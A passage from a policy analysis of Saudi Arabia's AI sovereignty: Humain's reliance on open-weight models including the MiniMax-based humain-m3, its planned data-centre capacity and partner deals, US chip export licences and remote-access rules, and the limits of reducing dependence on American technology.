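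Developers could also stop publishing their models for reasons unrelated to Saudi Arabia. Consensus Drift notes that Meta judged its Muse Spark model unsuitable for open release in its current form, and that Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, was signalling a more closed approach. Companies have continued to release open models since then. *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model* (Liu, 2026) reports that the Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. It also cites a Hugging Face finding that in almost every month of 2026 the largest and best-performing open model from a Chinese lab was bigger than anything an American lab released. A strategy that relies on the largest open models therefore depends considerably on Chinese companies continuing to release them.

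If they stopped, Saudi Arabia would need people who could build a successor. ALLaM gave Humain's engineers some of that experience. Commissioning humain-m3 from MiniMax probably gave them less, because a customer learns less from receiving a model than from training one. Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, took a more favourable view in Liu's article, arguing that MiniMax had supplied the core technology and initial weights, and that the Saudis now had infrastructure they could control, upgrade and adapt at a manageable cost. Liu was writing for Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in promoting Chinese models, but Chen's claims about control and adaptation are reasonable. The claim about upgrading is more doubtful. Humain can improve the model it has, but a new generation would have to come from MiniMax, another developer or a much stronger team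 in Riyadh.

Changing to another developer would take work too. Wallstreetcn, which is enthusiastic about the deal, points out that a customer who switches to a different base model must repeat the evaluation, training and deployment, and sees this as a reason customers will stay with MiniMax. For the Saudi side, this extra work is a mild form of the lock-in that open weights are supposed to prevent. Switching is still much less disruptive than losing a closed model, because the old model keeps working during the move.

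The ministry would also need chips to run the files. MiniMax-M3 stores each parameter in two bytes, so its weights take up about 856 gigabytes. An H200 has about 140 gigabytes of memory, so the ministry would need at least seven of them just to load the model at full precision. MiniMax's model card on Dell's Hugging Face page lists a server with these chips as compatible. Both the server and the chips are American designs, so replacing American models does not end the dependence on American hardware.

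The ministry would not know everything that MiniMax had put into the model, either. A model's weights are just numbers, and nobody can yet tell from them what the developer taught it to say or avoid. Engineers can ask the model thousands of questions and retrain it where they dislike the answers, and Humain's planned safety training should help with this. But this corrects only the behaviour that somebody thinks to test for, and a model might have been trained to treat a sensitive political subject in a way that Saudi testers never notice. Training from scratch on known data is the surest way to avoid this problem.

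### What other countries have chosen

Saudi Arabia is one of many countries with AI projects that adapt existing models. By June 2026 the CNAS index covered 184 government-backed AI projects in 67 countries. About 63 of them were developing models, and 25 of these named an existing model as their base. Fourteen of the 25 named Llama. Consensus Drift analysed data up to January, when 40 projects had disclosed how they built their models. Of these, 19 started from open weights, 17 started from scratch, and 4 did both. About three-fifths of the foreign base models are American. Chinese base models were rare before 2025 but are now used in six countries, not counting Humain's new model.

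However, the trend is partly towards training from scratch, which Amin has set aside for now. In CNAS's index, the number of projects doing this has more than doubled, to 21. Wallstreetcn instead attributes to CNAS a finding that projects adapting open-weight models had more than doubled since the end of 2024. CNAS's analysts explain the increase in training from scratch by governments' fear of losing access to foreign providers. Martin raised the same danger with Amin, but these governments have drawn the opposite conclusion to Amin's.

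Countries that train their own models get a weaker model that they fully control. Switzerland, for example, trained Apertus from scratch. Apertus is well below the frontier, but the Canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents and found that it translated them better than Meta's Llama Scout. ALLaM could do similar work for the Saudi state, even if it never becomes the frontier model that Amin hopes for.

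## Infrastructure sovereignty: Saudi data centres, American chips and American clouds

A Saudi ministry can keep a copy of a model indefinitely, but it needs data centres and chips to run it. Amin plans far more of both than the Kingdom itself needs. He hopes to make Saudi Arabia the world's third major centre for AI computing, and in February 2026 he said it could also become the biggest exporter of AI tokens, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia aims to become world’s largest AI token exporter* (2026). Exporting tokens, the units by which AI companies commonly charge, means running models in Saudi Arabia for customers abroad.

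Only about 1% of Humain's customers for AI processing were in the Kingdom, Semafor reported in August 2025, and the computing hub Humain ran with the American chip company Groq had users in more than 130 countries. Kahn (2025), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang earnings call namechecked Saudi AI company Humain*, reported a Saudi belief that the Kingdom could serve AI software for 30% less than it would cost in the United States. A successful export business would earn money for the Saudi state, but whether it would also give the state control over computing depends on who owns the machines.

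### Targets and working capacity

In August 2025 Humain planned to build 1.9 gigawatts (GW) of data centres by 2030 and 6 GW by 2034. It later raised the 2034 figure to 6.6 GW. On 7 September 2026 Amin told Martin that the company was building towards 3 GW, but two days later Hancock still reported 1.9 GW by 2030. By November the plan was 3 GW by 2030, according to TradeArabia's *Aramco acquires 49pc stake in Saudi PIF company Humain* (2026).

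Working capacity is much smaller. According to official Saudi data cited by Hancock, the Kingdom's data centres had a combined capacity of 467 megawatts (MW) across all operators in early 2026. Humain does not appear to publish its own total. In August 2025 it expected to open sites in Riyadh and Dammam in the second quarter of 2026, with up to 100 MW at first, according to Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips* (2025).

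At LEAP in 2026, Humain launched a cloud service that runs on Nvidia chips. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN launches NVIDIA AI cloud* reports that Humain plans to expand the service to about 35 MW by mid-2027. That is just over 1% of 3 GW, though Humain also has other capacity. Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that by September customers were also using chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival.

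Humain is relying on American companies for most of the growth. *Saudi AI Ambitions Create a U.S. Opening* (Dent, 2026) reports five deals with American firms or groups of firms in the week of LEAP alone. The table combines the main ones with earlier deals described by Kahn, Semafor, Evertiq and Middle East AI News. The figures overlap because Nvidia also supplies chips for the xAI and AWS sites.

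| Company | Role | Announced scale |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | 500 MW over five years; later, up to 600,000 GPUs in Saudi Arabia and the US over three years |
| AMD, with Cisco | Chips, networking and a joint venture | Up to 1 GW by 2030 |
| Qualcomm | Chips | 200 MW, starting in 2026 |
| Groq | Chips for running models | A hub already working in 2025 |
| xAI | Tenant | 500 MW |
| AWS | Cloud operator | An "AI Zone" in Riyadh, with a 50 MW deal in 2026 |
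| Together AI | Cloud partner | 250 MW |
| Microsoft | Software partner | ALLaM and Humain's workflow platform inside Microsoft products |

In October 2026, Humain and the Saudi developer DataVolt signed a preliminary framework agreement with the cloud company Nebius for a large AI campus in NEOM, the planned city on the Red Sea, according to TradeArabia's *Humain, DataVolt join forces with Nebius for giga AI campus in NEOM* (2026).

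### What 100 megawatts costs and who controls it

Amin gave Martin a cost of $11 million to $12 million per megawatt, which comes to $1.1 billion to $1.2 billion for a 100 MW site and $33 billion to $36 billion for 3 GW. Humain has since invited bids to build a 100 MW site in Riyadh, and MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) estimates the contract at $1 billion for engineering, equipment and construction. That is close to Amin's figure for a site of that size, which suggests that his covers the building, power and cooling but not the GPUs.

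The GPUs probably cost more than the building. Humain's original deal with AMD was worth $10 billion for 500 MW, or $2 billion per 100 MW. If that rate is typical, a 100 MW site costs about $3 billion including chips, and whoever buys the chips pays roughly two-thirds of that.

Amin said Humain builds some sites to suit hyperscalers, "and they purchase the GPUs". Humain also runs its own cloud. The table compares who would control each part of a 100 MW site under the two arrangements. Humain has not published its contracts with hyperscalers, so the last two entries for a build-to-suit site are based on what such a deal would normally involve.

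| Part of the site | Humain's own cloud | Build-to-suit site |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Saudi state or Humain | Saudi state or Humain |
| Power | Saudi grid | Saudi grid |
| Building | Humain, sometimes with partners | Humain, sometimes with partners |
| Chips | Humain, under US licence | Hyperscaler, under US licence |
| Cloud software | Humain, on Nvidia systems | Hyperscaler |
| Contracts with users | Humain | Hyperscaler |

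Humain's own cloud gives the state real control over computing. The Saudi Ministry of Commerce uses it for inspections, fraud detection and business registration. If the United States stopped all chip exports, the ministry could keep using the installed machines for some years, until too many had failed or become outdated. Nvidia might also withdraw software updates and repairs, which would shorten that time.

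A build-to-suit site gives the state rent, electricity sales, some jobs and legal authority over the premises, but no computing capacity. A Saudi ministry that wanted to use the GPUs would have to become the hyperscaler's customer, and American courts could still order the hyperscaler to hand over data it controlled.

In a crisis the state could cut off the site's power or seize the machines. But it could do this only once, because no American company would then send more. Seizing the machines would also be worth less than taking over an oil field, because AI chips lose much of their value within a few years and oil in the ground does not.

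Humain has a financial reason to prefer foreign tenants. Amin said that lenders first ask who has agreed to buy the capacity, and that Humain sells all of it before deployment. To a lender, a large American company is a safer customer than a Saudi start-up. But if Humain sells all its capacity in advance, it has none left for a national emergency unless its contracts let it take some back.

### The American licence

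Humain needs US government permission to buy advanced American chips for Saudi Arabia. In November 2025 the government allowed it to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, then among Nvidia's most advanced chips, and gave the same allowance to G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. According to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*, both companies must meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", and officials will keep checking that they do. Amin wrote on LinkedIn that Humain had received "the full export control approvals", according to Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN*.

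Calling the licence "full" overstated it, because it had a limit and continuing conditions. In *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, Soliman (2026) called on the department to publish the requirements so that companies would know what to expect. He also estimated that 1 GW of computing needs about 500,000 chips. At that rate, 35,000 chips would use 70 MW. Humain's estimate for a later order, 27,000 GPUs for 84 MW, implies about 109 MW for the same number. By either estimate, the licence covers enough chips for roughly one 100 MW site, and 3 GW would take between 27 and 43 times as many.

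In 2025 Humain, Nvidia and Amazon planned to put 150,000 chips in the Riyadh AI Zone. By the same arithmetic, the 50 MW in the 2026 AWS deal would power only 16,000 to 25,000, so the deal can be no more than a first stage of that plan.

The Commerce Department does not appear to have announced another licence for Humain since, but it seldom publishes individual licences, so Humain may have received more. In October 2026 Humain announced the 84 MW expansion with Nvidia. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that deliveries were due to begin that quarter and that Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin systems were to follow in 2027. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that an unnamed American customer will get 50 MW of it, so at most 34 MW remains for everyone else.

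Amin gave up little when he promised, while seeking the 2025 licence, to avoid Huawei equipment. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025), in *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, reported that Huawei could not yet make enough AI chips to sell them outside China, and that new American guidance treated using them anywhere as a breach of export controls. If Huawei's chips later became good and plentiful, Humain would have ruled out the most obvious supplier beyond Washington's control.

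The promise covers Humain, not the whole Kingdom. Dent notes that other Saudi companies made deals with Chinese firms during LEAP, including one between the telecom operator Mobily and BytePlus to build cloud infrastructure. Saudi Arabia can therefore keep using some Chinese technology while its main AI company stays acceptable to Washington.

### What the Emirates received

In July 2026 the United States moved the UAE to "A:5", a group of countries with favourable access to controlled American technology. Emirati government agencies and approved companies can now buy advanced chips without a licence. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) noted that no other country in the Middle East had this status. Saudi Arabia still lacked it in September.

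The same status might not automatically cover Humain. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) does not extend the approval for government agencies to companies that the government owns. If Saudi Arabia received identical terms, its ministries could buy chips freely, but Humain would need its own approval.

The rule also lets two Emirati AI companies buy chips without a licence for now, but they must become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again. G42's executives have held early talks about selling a majority stake to American firms, according to Hancock.

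Soliman, who advises on AI infrastructure at the consultancy McLarty Associates and favours closer technology ties between the Gulf and the United States, told Hancock that Humain was preparing for a similar arrangement. He sees outside investors and "a possible American majority" as the way for the two companies to keep their access to American technology. This is a plausible way to secure chips, but it would undo much of the purpose of a national AI company, because Americans could then control the business that was supposed to make Saudi Arabia independent.

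Humain has so far been owned entirely by PIF and Aramco, the state oil company, which took a 49% stake in November 2026. It has brought in outside money for its projects rather than in the company itself, including a $3 billion commitment from the American investment firm Blackstone. That money helps pay for data centres, but it probably does not make Humain American enough to satisfy the US government.

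### The November 2026 rule on Chinese customers

On 19 November 2026 the United States extended its controls on selling chips to cover renting them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) applies to data centres "wherever located" that supply a significant amount of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to these data centres. An operator also needs a licence if it starts serving these customers on that scale after the chips arrive.

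Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. Nvidia's H100, an older chip, has about 15,800 units, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. Far fewer of the Blackwell chips that Humain buys would reach it. An operator also has to add up the computing it provides across linked data centres.

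The rule introduces a new licence requirement for five countries. Saudi Arabia is not one of them, but it already needed licences. The rule matters to Humain mainly because it limits whom the company can serve. Humain can presumably keep running humain-m3 for Saudi users, since that supplies no computing to a Chinese company. If MiniMax wanted to rent a few hundred of Humain's newest GPUs to train the next version, Humain would probably need a licence. It might also need one to sell a Chinese company very large amounts of a model's output, because the rule covers indirect access too.

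Humain therefore has to check who owns its customers and refuse some of them under US rules, even when it owns the machines and they are in Saudi Arabia. Amin's "Switzerland" can be neutral about where models come from but not about who rents the computers. The Saudi government has a reason to help enforce these rules, since the US Commerce Department says it may impose new restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion.

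### How far the Kingdom can reduce its dependence

Dent concludes that the leverage Saudi Arabia hopes to build "still runs through the United States". She was the Pentagon's director for the Gulf and writes about what Washington should do, so she sees this dependence as useful. She recommends giving the Kingdom more chips in stages, in return for monitoring, cybersecurity and limits on Chinese access. She also wants to include AI in wider talks on arms sales and civil nuclear power. Linking these issues would be risky for Saudi Arabia, because a dispute over nuclear fuel could then delay GPU shipments.

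Critics of American power describe much the same relationship. Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) finds that the Gulf states combine "subordination to the US private sector with national investment". It argues that they put money into Silicon Valley for years and got little technology in return, but are now at least building data centres and training models at home. This is a fair account of what Humain gains, since a country can acquire skills, buildings and income while remaining the junior partner.

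Humain tries to limit the risk of dependence mainly by buying from several suppliers. Buying from AMD, Qualcomm and Groq gives it better prices and some protection if Nvidia runs short or favours other customers, but almost no protection against the US government, because the Commerce Department licenses all their exports.

Mutual dependence is a better answer. Arab News' *The AI alliance rewriting Washington’s Gulf strategy* (2026) presents the Gulf states as partners in the physical infrastructure of AI, whose importance to Washington no longer rests only on oil, shipping lanes and bases. Arab News is a Saudi newspaper, but American analysts have made similar points. Patel and colleagues wrote that the Gulf was joining at a time when American data centres were reaching the limits of the power grid. Soliman (2025), in *Saudi Arabia’s AI ambition, and what it means for the United States*,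 called the Gulf a "swing region" whose alignment with Washington was not guaranteed.

This gives Riyadh some bargaining power, which grows as American companies build there. But a break would hurt Saudi Arabia more. Humain's expansion would stop as soon as the supply of chips was cut off. American companies would lose some capacity but could look for more in the Emirates or elsewhere, and the drone strikes of March 2026 have already given them a reason to spread their sites. Amin also faces an awkward trade-off, because the build-to-suit sites that make American companies most dependent on Saudi Arabia are the ones where the Saudi state controls the least computing.

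Designing chips in Saudi Arabia would take much longer. Humain and Qualcomm agreed in 2025 to set up a semiconductor design centre, which Soliman counted among the most important results of President Trump's visit that May. Patel and colleagues described the underlying agreement as non-binding. The centre could train Saudi engineers, some of whom might eventually design a chip owned by a Saudi company. The company would still need a foreign factory to make it, and American export controls can apply to chips made abroad with American technology.
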